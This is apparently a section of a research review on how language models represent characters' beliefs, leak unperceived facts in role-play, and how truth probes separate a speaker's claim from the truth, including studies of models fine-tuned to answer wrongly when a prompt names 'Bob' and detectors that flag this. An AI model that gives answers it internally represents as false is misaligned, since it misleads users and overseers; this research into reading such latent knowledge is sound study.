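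The stories are also simpler than most testimony. They state who can see whom, and the prompt explains that a character forms beliefs only by acting or observing. A reader of a news report usually has to work out what a witness could see from details such as where the witness was standing. Each container in the stories also gets only one drink, so a character who doesn't see it filled has no belief about its contents. The main experiments therefore test whether the model tracks ignorance more than whether it tracks false belief. The researchers found similar layer ranges on stories like Noor's, which include false beliefs, but could not repeat every test on them.

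Each experiment used 80 samples that the model answered correctly. Llama-3-70B was right on 95% of the stories without visibility sentences and 92% of those with them, so this restriction excluded few of its answers. It would matter more for weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% and 31%, respectively, and the experiments can't show whether its lookbacks failed or it used some other method.

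### Beliefs, photographs and copied variables

Nothing in a system of order labels is specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues asked whether the rest of the process is specific to minds by comparing three tasks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the first, a character looks away while an object moves. In the second, someone photographs an object before it moves, and the model must say where the object appears in the photograph. The third is a few lines of Python. If `b = a.copy()`, then `b` keeps its old value when `a` changes, but if `b = a`, then `b` changes too.

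One experiment swapped the output of one attention head at a time between matched prompts. Heads in layers 29 to 35 mattered most when the prompts differed in whether a belief, photograph or code variable was out of date. Heads in layers 36 to 46 mattered most when the prompts differed in the answer. Largely the same heads detected outdated beliefs, photographs and variables. Across all heads, effects on the belief task had a correlation of 0.76 with effects on the photograph task and 0.90 with effects on the code task.

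The researchers also averaged the difference in activations between outdated and up-to-date photographs and added it to prompts about beliefs. This moved the answer toward the alternative location slightly more than adding the difference taken from beliefs did. Other transfers were weaker. On prompts about photographs, the difference from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the difference from photographs, and the difference from code had only 23%. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also uses some computation specific to beliefs.

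Using the same heads for people and objects could help a model weigh testimony. An old photograph, a map and a witness who left early all preserve an earlier state of the world, and a reader should treat them alike in that respect. But the experiments cover only sources that missed a change. It's unclear whether the same heads would help when a witness had a poor view or misunderstood what they saw.

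Steele and colleagues asked how a model that reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "In reality the cup is red" keeps the two colors apart. They found a small part of the activations, which they call the value slot, that held a color, and swapping it changed the model's answer. But a swap they had developed for questions about Anna's belief worked nearly as well on questions about reality, at 89% to 95% of full strength in their main comparisons. The value slot therefore doesn't determine whether the color is believed or real.

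The model selects between the cup's real color and the color Anna believes it to be when it processes the question. The researchers took activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object, in a different color, and inserted part of them at the end of the question about the cup. In every case, the model's answer switched from the real color to the one Anna believed, and it never gave the color from the other text. Inserting activations from a text about reality switched the answer from Anna's belief to the real color.

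A probe on the activations at the color word perfectly distinguished sentences that described a belief from those that described a fact, even though the part of those activations that controlled the answer did not encode this difference.

Steele and colleagues also found that when a story stated a belief directly, adding a sentence about what the character could see almost never changed the model's answer. When the model had to infer the belief, swapping which painter the character saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. In both situations the belief ended up in largely the same slot. In a small test with GPT-4o mini, however, a new observation could override a stated belief. When the character watched someone repaint the object after the story had stated the character's belief, the model gave the new color 91% of the time. When the character missed the repainting, the model kept the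 stated color 84% of the time.

### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

In these tests, a model answers questions about a character. Models do worse when they speak as characters, as they do in games and simulations. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a character who doesn't understand Spanish and overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model playing the character can translate the sentence, but the character could only report that the mechanics were speaking Spanish.

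Each of Zhang's 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counts how often replies name the fact from their own scene, then subtracts how often they name the twin's. Lucky guesses cancel out because a character who guesses "the basement" is as likely to match one scene as the other. A difference of 100 percentage points would mean that every reply revealed the hidden fact.

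Eleven open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters often failed. The difference was 67 points when the scene only listed the languages the character knew, and 72 points when the speech was in English but the scene marked it as inaudible to the character. Clearer statements helped but didn't solve the problem.

| How the scene states the limit | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lists the character's languages | 67 |
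| Marks the speech as not understood | 45 |
| Lists the languages and adds a sentence saying the character doesn't speak this one | 34 |
| Marks the speech as inaudible | 72 |
| Also narrates that the character can't hear it | 46 |

When Zhang asked these models separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where the models answered correctly, their characters still leaked the content at a rate of 68 points. For example, one character said, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

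The same thing happened in simpler scenes with invented characters. The difference was 75 points for unheard speech, 61 for unseen actions, 72 for other people's private messages and 36 for speech in an unknown language. The leaks also affected decisions. In four models, changing the hidden location raised the share of characters who searched there by 49 to 63 points.

Most of the proprietary models avoided the problem. The next table gives their results, and those of a large open model, when the companion asked what the speaker had said. On this question, the smaller open models averaged 82 points in the first column and 87 in the second.

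| Model | Languages listed | Marked inaudible | Marked not understood | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 43.4 | 21.2 |

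These runs used the lowest reasoning setting available. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26 points to 3 when the scene listed the character's languages. The proprietary models repeated the speech in about 99% of scenes where the character could understand it, so they weren't avoiding leaks by saying as little as possible.

Whether a model leaked unheard speech could depend on details that should be irrelevant. Gemma-4-31B never did so in one format, but its leakage rose to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. Changing the character description raised the difference for Qwen3.8-27B from 9 to 68 points. When Zhang changed the instructions, description, layout and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point.

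Zhang suggests that the leaks come from training on fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that the characters failed to notice, so a model trained on them has had much practice continuing a scene with full knowledge of it. Models also leaked nearly as much when Zhang asked them to act as the scene's author and write the character's line, which supports this explanation. But the experiments didn't examine activations, so they can't establish the cause.

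This kind of leak could distort how a model weighs testimony, though none of these experiments tested this. Suppose a model judges a report partly by predicting what a witness who couldn't see the event would have said. If the truth leaks into that prediction, the model would overestimate how often badly placed witnesses are right and give their reports too much weight.

### Making a character's ignorance explicit

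In an exploratory test on four models, Zhang found that adding examples of how a character with limited knowledge speaks to the prompt reduced leaks by 40 points. Asking the model to list what the character could perceive before replying cut leaks by 65% on average across the 11 models. But this worked only when the list left out what the character couldn't perceive, and six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases.

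Removing the hidden content from the prompt worked best. Zhang's program replaced each event that the character couldn't perceive with what they could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." This reduced leaks from 61 points to zero, and characters still reported what they were allowed to know. This method requires a program that already tracks who perceived what, as a game does. When the models had to filter the scene themselves, they often removed permitted content too. One returned only that Casey had said something in Japanese, even though the character understood Japanese.

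In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) keep the hidden events in the story and have the model state that the character doesn't know about them. They first edited false-belief stories, using existing records of who perceived what to add "Liam does not know that" before each event Liam had missed. This substantially improved the models' answers about false beliefs without worsening their answers about true ones.

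Stories don't usually come with such notes, so PICTURE prompts the model to write down which events the character does and doesn't know about, and then to think step by step. The table compares it with a direct question, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and SimToM, in which the model first removes the events that the character missed. BigToM contains natural stories like Noor's, ToMi has stories built from templates, and FANToM has conversations that one speaker leaves and rejoins. The figures are for false-belief questions only.

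| Method | GPT-4o: BigToM | GPT-4o: ToMi | GPT-4o: FANToM | Qwen3-8B: BigToM | Qwen3-8B: ToMi | Qwen3-8B: FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 88.6% | 80.2% | 52.5% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 28.7% |
| Step by step | 90.2% | 83.3% | 76.8% | 73.3% | 72.0% | 59.9% |
| Hide missed events (SimToM) | 91.5% | 88.1% | 79.6% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 63.7% |
| State what is unknown (PICTURE) | 96.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 95.0% | 85.3% | 67.1% |

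Across the four models in the main experiment (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2), PICTURE scored an average of 7.3 percentage points higher than the best competing method on each benchmark. The gains held on three somewhat newer open models, including Qwen3-8B. A model like GPT-5 would have less to gain because it already makes almost no mistakes on simple false-belief tasks.

Jeon and Lee examined 50 false-belief questions to see why hiding events worked less well than PICTURE. With SimToM, which hides events, GPT-3.5 wrongly kept events the character had missed in 18% of cases and wrongly treated known events as unknown in 30%. With PICTURE, the rates were 2% and 6%. Jeon and Lee attribute the lower rates to PICTURE letting the model explain the character's perspective in ordinary prose, without having to produce an edited story. Consistent with this explanation, adding a hiding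 step after PICTURE's reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's score on FANToM from 58% to 35%.

This is compatible with Zhang's finding that hiding works best, because Zhang's program had a correct record of what each character could perceive, whereas SimToM relies on the model's own judgment. When Zhang's models filtered the scenes themselves, they made the same kind of mistake as Jeon and Lee's. The tasks also differ. PICTURE helps a model answer questions about a character, and many of Zhang's models could already do that but still leaked the content when they spoke as the character. It would be worth testing PICTURE on role-play.

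PICTURE also depends on getting the character's perspective right. Jeon and Lee looked at 50 questions that GPT-3.5 still got wrong when using PICTURE. In 80% of them, the model had misjudged what the character knew, for example by confusing the order in which people left and objects moved.

A system can also keep a running record of what each character knows. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes NarraWorld, a memory for programs that write long stories. Suppose Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. An ordinary memory stores only the latest location, so the next chapter may have Leo walk straight to the book. NarraWorld stores the key's location separately from what Leo and Mara each believe, and records whether a character observed something, heard about it or inferred it. In the next chapter, Leo checks the drawer, finds it empty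 and asks Mara.

On a benchmark of story consistency, NarraWorld's error score was 0.185, compared with 0.385 for the next best memory system. That comparison tests the whole design, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping separate beliefs. The system uses a language model to build its memory, so if the model wrongly records that Leo saw the key move, the mistake can affect every later chapter.

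## Whether activations separate a speaker's claim from the truth

In the story about Noor and her pitcher, the narrator stated what was true, and probes could read both the truth and Noor's belief. Testimony rarely comes with a reliable narrator to say whether it is true. Suppose a tour guide quoted in a prompt says that Marseille is the capital of France. A model that learned the right answer in pretraining might represent the claim as false and also represent that the guide made it. Or the guide's claim might override what the model had learned. Researchers study which of these happens with truth probes, which classify statements as true or false from a model's activations.

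### Building a truth probe

Current work on truth probes largely goes back to two papers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained probes to find truth without labels showing which statements were true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) used a simpler method, training probes on labeled statements.

To build a labeled probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". They run the model on each one and record the activations in one layer, often at the last token. They average the activations for the true statements (μ₁) and for the false ones (μ₀), and take the difference:

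w = μ₁ − μ₀

score of a new statement = w · h

Here h is the list of activations for the new statement, and a higher score means the statement is more likely to be true. A natural cutoff is halfway between the two groups' average scores. If there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones, w would be (2, −1) and the cutoff would be 2.5. A statement with activations (2.5, 1) would score 4, so the probe would classify it as true.

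Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that Marks and Tegmark found this method works better on unfamiliar text than other probes do, and that its directions are more effective in causal interventions.

The direction reflects whatever differs on average between the two groups, which may not be what the researchers intended to capture. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed two directions from multiple-choice science questions. They computed the first by comparing each question followed by its right answer with the question alone, and the second by comparing right answers with wrong ones. The first direction mostly captured the presence of an answer, and using it to choose among the options scored 28% on Gemma-2-2B. Using the second scored 67%, while choosing the option to which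 the model assigned the highest probability scored 44%.

A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain something that matched the labels. That might be truth, or familiarity if the true statements were also better known. The model may not use it, because a later layer can map two perfectly separated groups to the same output, as Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*.

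### Searching for truth without labels

Labels require someone who knows the answers, which is a problem if the aim is to find out what a model knows and people don't. The method that Burns and colleagues proposed, contrast-consistent search, relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It appends "Yes" and then "No" to each question and records the activations for both. Next it subtracts the average for all the "Yes" prompts and the average for all the "No" prompts, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. It then trains a probe to turn each set of activations into a probability of being true, by minimizing

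loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that avoids contradiction by assigning 50% every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The method doesn't identify which end of the resulting scale means "true", so researchers still need a few labels or some other clue.

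Many things besides truth satisfy this condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the minimum loss. Let a be 1 if a person, Alice, would answer yes to a question and 0 if she would answer no. A probe with p(yes) = a and p(no) = 1 − a makes the first term zero, because the probabilities add up to one, and the second term zero, because one of them is always zero. This works even if all of Alice's answers are wrong, because they are still as consistent as the true ones.

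The proof shows only that such probes are possible. Training might still favor truth, if truth were the most prominent property in the activations.

### Alice's opinion of a film

Farquhar and colleagues tested which property contrast-consistent search finds in practice by giving Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods did well with an ordinary prompt. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The two simpler methods sorted the prompts by their last word instead, and so did many of the 50 probes they trained with contrast-consistent search from different random starting points.

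In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random, so her opinion carried no information about the review. The prompt then asked what the model thought. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews.

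The activations still contained the right answer. A plot of them showed two large groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, and each group was divided by what the review actually said. Probes trained with labels also worked well in all the experiments. The activations represented the claim and the truth separately, but the claim was more prominent, and nothing in a method without labels favored the truth. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, gave a similarly clear result only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

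The researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation. Each prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a probe could predict Alice's opinion by detecting whether the last word repeated hers, even if the model did not represent what anyone thinks.

In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a passage. This avoids the problem, because Alice never gives an opinion on the passage being tested. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On new passages about companies, almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes did well on other topics, so they had learned the task. The other two methods mostly identified the companies correctly.

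The choice of prompt also affects probe accuracy when nobody in the prompt is wrong. On TruthfulQA, the Professor Smith prompt that made a model's answers more truthful also made the unsupervised probes on Chinchilla more accurate. The prompt's instructions also improved the probes' accuracy without the professor.

### Bob's mistakes

Mallen and colleagues tested whether labeled probes keep tracking the truth when the model gives a wrong answer. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks. The training answer was always correct when the prompt named Alice, but followed a rule that produced plausible mistakes when it named Bob. For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob answers whether it is in the Eastern Hemisphere.

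The researchers trained probes on prompts that named Alice and tested them on prompts that named Bob. In the training prompts, the right answer was also the answer the model would give, so a probe could have learned to predict either one. In Bob's prompts, the right answer differed from the answer the model would give.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's the probe had recovered:

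share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The table gives its results on some of the tasks.

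| Question | What Bob goes by | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether it is in the Eastern Hemisphere | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any word from a list of positive words | 92% |
| Does the first sentence imply or contradict the second? | Whether the second contains a negation | 86% |
| Is this the right sum? | Whether it is the right sum with the first digit raised by one | 81% |
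| Is this the right answer to a science question? | Whether it appears in the accompanying passage | 40% |

The models apparently represented the right answer even when producing Bob's answer didn't require it. Bob's rule for reviews involves no judgment of whether the review is positive, yet the probe recovered even more there than on addition. The addition result may seem unsurprising, since the model has to work out the right sum to make Bob's mistake.

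In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually matched the truth on Bob's, but in later layers they sometimes matched the model's wrong output. The last layer still contained information about the truth, since a probe trained there with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. But a probe trained only on Alice's prompts could not reliably extract that information.

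Contrast-consistent search also did better here than one might expect from the experiments with films. When trained on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap and rarely matched Bob's claims. When trained on prompts from both speakers, as one would use a method that needs no labels, it recovered only 15%. Mixing speakers with different beliefs seems to have made the truth harder to identify.

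Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of Bob. It records how probes in every layer usually respond to Alice's easy questions and flags prompts that produce an unusual pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. So even where a probe can't recover the right answer, the activations may show that the model has switched to an unreliable speaker.

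### Reading a political perspective

Farquhar and colleagues expected models to represent the beliefs of many groups, including political ones. Political perspective has since become one of the better-documented cases.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three seven-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of Congress. They recorded each attention head's activations just before the statement began and trained linear probes on them to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

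In each model, the probe on the best attention head ranked politicians left out of its training in nearly the right order, with a correlation of about 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones.

Since the prompt contained little besides a name, the models might have memorized the scores. To test this, the researchers applied the same probes, without further training, to prompts that began a report from one of 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions correlated with human ratings of the outlets' political slant at 0.72 to 0.80, so the probes had found something that politicians and newspapers share. Pushing activations along the probes' directions also made the models' essays more liberal or more conservative on all nine issues tested, though more reliably on some than on others.

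A reader of anonymous testimony has to infer the speaker's perspective from the text. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and separated Republicans' tweets from Democrats' with an AUROC of 0.935. Some of this separation may come from topics and vocabulary that one party favors, but a human reader would use those cues too.

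These probes identify which side a speaker is on, not how accurate the speaker is or what the speaker could observe. But they suggest that a truth probe might learn to recognize a political camp instead of truth if most of the statements labeled true in its training set came from that camp.

### When the truth direction reverses

A truth probe should respond to some context, because "The cup is red" can be true in one story and false in another. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that probes respond to earlier sentences that support or contradict a statement, but often also to sentences that should make no difference. When the researchers moved a premise's activations along the truth direction, the conclusion's could move too, so the direction seems to play some part in how models draw inferences.

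Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious problem in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions about basic science. Then they added a short exchange before the questions in which a user announces "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. The probe now scored false answers as more factual than true ones, apparently because it had learned which answer the model was supposed to give.

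The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts, with correct labels, to the training data, and the resulting probe tracked the truth with or without the instruction. They tested it on conversations that other models had taken part in or that a model had scripted. Gemma was shown these as if it had said the assistant's lines. In one, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe still separated true from false answers on basic science, but on questions about chakras it rated false answers as truer than true ones. Gemma's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on basic science.

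In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's scores on that subject swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. But the scores hardly moved when the assistant had written a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations had.

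This suggests that activations can separate a claim from the truth when the claim belongs to an explicit fiction, but less well when the model has taken on the role of the person making it. Lampinen and colleagues likewise think the reversals reflect role-play more than a change in what the model knows. But they tested only a few conversations and did not show that the probe's direction affects the answers.

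It isn't clear why a conversation affected the probes so much more than Bob's name did. One possible reason is model size. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the size of the largest model that Mallen and colleagues used, and there was little change in one with 4 billion. If size is the explanation, results from small models may make truth probes look more dependable than they are in the much larger models people now use.

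### What probes add to the model's own answers

Probes also transfer poorly between kinds of question. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes that detect wrong answers generalize within a skill but not across skills. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for science questions and for TruthfulQA were nearly unrelated in most of the models they tested. In three small models, a direction from science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing the most probable answer, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45 points.

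A direction learned from TruthfulQA might only track whether a claim is a well-known myth, so the larger gain may not show that models know the truth and repeat myths anyway. Such a direction would still be useful, but it would not help with a witness's mistake that nobody else has made. The method also failed when the models had to produce their own answers. For each trivia question, a model wrote five answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's first choice. Perfect selection would have reached 46.7%.

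Whether hidden activations reveal more than the output depends on the task and on what else the researchers allow for. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) describes linear models that used a few dozen labeled examples to estimate economic statistics from activations. They often beat the language model's written estimates, particularly for less common statistics. Several papers from the autumn of 2026 are more skeptical about detecting wrong answers:

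- In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a detector that already used the model's output raised AUROC by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were below 0.005, partly because the detector was already close to perfect.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with predictions from features of the prompt, such as the kind of question. Activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most, which was within the noise. They were more informative about whether the model would refuse or make something up. That is the model's own decision, so its activations must encode it, whereas nothing forces them to encode whether an answer matches the world.
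- *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of a written answer predicted its correctness at least as well as probes did.

The last of these papers also has a case where a probe does better than the model's own output. An ant walks across a grid, and the model has to judge a proposed final position. The researchers picked incorrect positions that nobody could spot without following the path, and a classifier that saw only the proposed position scored exactly 0.5. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54, so there was little hidden knowledge to find.

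Another control is to predict a model's errors from a different model's activations. If that works as well as using the model's own activations, the probe is probably detecting which questions are hard. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, built their experiments around this comparison.

### Four things a truth probe might read

When a probe labels a speaker's claim "true", it may be detecting the claim's truth, the answer the model is about to give, the speaker's belief, or how common the claim is in the training text. These often coincide because most speakers believe what they say, common claims are more often true than random ones, and developers train models to give true answers. To tell them apart, researchers need examples in which they differ.

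| Alternative to truth | Control | A probe that reads truth should |
|---|---|---|
| The model's expected answer | Use prompts that make the model answer wrongly | Still favor the right answer |
| The speaker's belief | Assign the speaker's opinions at random | Give the same score whatever the speaker thinks |
| How common the claim is | Compare popular myths with true statements that few people write | Favor the rare truths |

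Neither of the two experiments closest to testimony separates the speaker's belief from the answer the model is about to give. Naming Bob in the prompt changes both the belief the model attributes to him and the answer expected from the model. The probes in the middle layers followed neither, which is good evidence that they read something closer to the truth. But when a probe in a later layer fails, it could be reading Bob's belief or the coming answer. The prompt about films says that everyone copies Alice, so the model may be predicting an answer that matches hers. Telling the model that Alice is usually wrong would separate her opinion from its answer. She should also express her opinion in words that don't reappear in the answer. Neither experiment varied whether the speaker had been in a position to know.

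One control of each kind may not be enough. Training the probe on opposite-day prompts made it robust to an instruction to answer wrongly, but not to a long conversation in which the model had played a believer.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that a probe detects how common a claim is rather than whether it is true. Researchers can measure how often a claim appears if the training corpus is public, or use the probability that the model gives the sentence as a rough substitute. A probe can find rare truths only if the model has learned them. Researchers can't compare a common error with a rare truth if every author repeated the error.

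A stricter test would use equal numbers of examples from all 16 combinations of true or false, expected or unexpected, believed or disbelieved, and common or rare. A probe that read only the speaker's belief, only the expected answer, or only commonness would then classify exactly half of the claims correctly. Even a probe that passed might be reading a signal that the model doesn't use when it combines sources.

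## How models read hearsay, hedges and unreliable narrators

Writers often indicate how someone came to a claim, and a reader can use that to estimate that person's vantage point even when the text doesn't describe it. In English, writers mostly use ordinary verbs such as "saw", "heard" and "thinks". Some languages have evidentials, grammatical forms that mark how the speaker came to know something, such as by sight or hearsay.

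### One sentence in four versions

Suppose a passenger asks whether the ferry left early, and an honest friend gives one of four answers.

| Answer | What the friend vouches for | Mira's vantage point | Chance that the ferry left early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira saw the ferry leave early | The early departure | She watched it | 95% |
| Mira knows that the ferry left early | The early departure | Unstated | 59% to 95% |
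| Mira heard that the ferry left early | That somebody told her | She relied on somebody else | 73% |
| Mira thinks that the ferry left early | Her belief | Unstated | 59% |

The percentages are only illustrations. They start from 50% and use the earlier formula for a witness who is right 95% of the time with a clear view and otherwise guesses. "Saw" implies a clear view. For "heard that", the passenger might give Mira's informant an even chance of one, and for "thinks", perhaps one chance in five. ("Heard the ferry leave" would be different, because then Mira heard the engines herself.)

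"Knows" is the hardest verb to weigh. A friend who says Mira "knows" the ferry left early is also claiming that it did, so the passenger has the friend's word as well as Mira's. But if the friend was at home and is just repeating what Mira believes, the passenger learns no more than from "thinks".

"Thinks" can also hint that the belief is wrong, since a friend who agreed with Mira could have just said that the ferry left early. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that both people and language models were more inclined to attribute a false belief to a character after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". The human bias was within the range of the 41 open-weight models tested. People were more sensitive than the models to what the character was in a position to know, and only 34% of the models showed any such sensitivity.

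### A detail stated as fact or as hearsay

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how much less a model changes its estimate when the same information comes as hearsay. Suppose the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, so it has probably rained. A model that learns there is a water-splashing festival nearby should lower its estimate that it rained, but by less if it learns only that someone said there was a festival.

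For each test item, Jhang gave the model a photo caption and asked for the probability of a statement about the scene. A separate prompt added one detail, written by a person to make the statement either more or less likely. The detail followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang ran 120 or 240 items on each of 15 setups, a few of which used the same model in different ways.

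When the detail was stated as fact, probabilities moved in the right direction on average in all 15 setups, by 16 to 29 percentage points. Presenting it as hearsay reduced that movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 setups and made no clear difference in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B. The table gives the average change in probability for five of the models.

| Model | Opposing detail, as fact | Opposing detail, as hearsay | Supporting detail, as fact | Supporting detail, as hearsay |
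|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high reasoning) | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −17.3 | −17.2 | +17.8 | +16.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +14.4 | +4.7 |

Jhang doesn't judge whether these discounts are the right size, because the items have no correct probabilities and no people did the same task. A rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose a statement has a 50% chance of being true, and a certain detail is 60% likely if the statement is true and 20% likely if it is false. Learning the detail as fact raises the statement's probability to 75%. If the reader has only the word of a speaker with a 50% chance of having had a clear view, the probability rises to about 60%, so hearsay reduces the increase by three fifths. If the speaker certainly had a clear view,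 hearsay reduces the increase by about an eighth.

In the 13 setups with a clear discount, hearsay reduced the movement by 11% to 37%. On these assumptions, a discount of that size would be appropriate if the speaker had a clear view at least three times in four. That may be about right for small talk about an everyday scene, but the discount would be too small for a rumor.

Hearsay also made models move their estimates in the wrong direction more often, from 9% to 12% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2. Ignoring hearsay can't explain this, because a model that gave it no weight should keep its original estimate. In one case, Gemma 4 26B gave 80% to a statement about two college football players in a game. Its estimate fell to 0% when the prompt stated as fact that the players were all ten years old, but rose to 100% when the prompt only reported someone saying so.

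Jhang suggests that people often add "someone said" when they doubt a claim, so a model may take the phrase as a reason to believe the opposite. Or the model may be reasoning about why someone would say it. Random variation could also explain part of the increase. In the first three setups, two answers to the same prompt differed by 2 to 10 points on average, and such noise more easily reverses small real movements.

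The way the question was asked also affected the estimates. When asked for a single number, models often gave one near 0% or 100%, which left little room for further evidence to push the estimate in that direction. Jhang therefore also asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them. For OLMo-2, this reduced the share of extreme answers from 42% to 5%, but it also reduced the movement in its estimates by 68%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of extreme answers fell from 25% to 14%, and movement fell by only about a tenth.

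For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the five estimates were about 9% more spread out after hearsay than after the same detail stated as fact, as one would expect if the spread reflected uncertainty about the source. For Qwen3-8B, run locally, they were 13% closer together after hearsay. Jhang looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, and the differences are small.

### Wordings that persuade without evidence

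A claim can be reported in many ways besides "someone said that." Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 kinds of wording across 3,462 facts and 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France, followed by a question. The researchers counted a model as persuaded only if it both affirmed the false answer and denied the true one.

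Some of the results match what a careful reader would do. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" and "The capital of France might be London" persuaded models less than most other wordings did. Appeals to authority, such as a mention of the World Factbook, persuaded them more.

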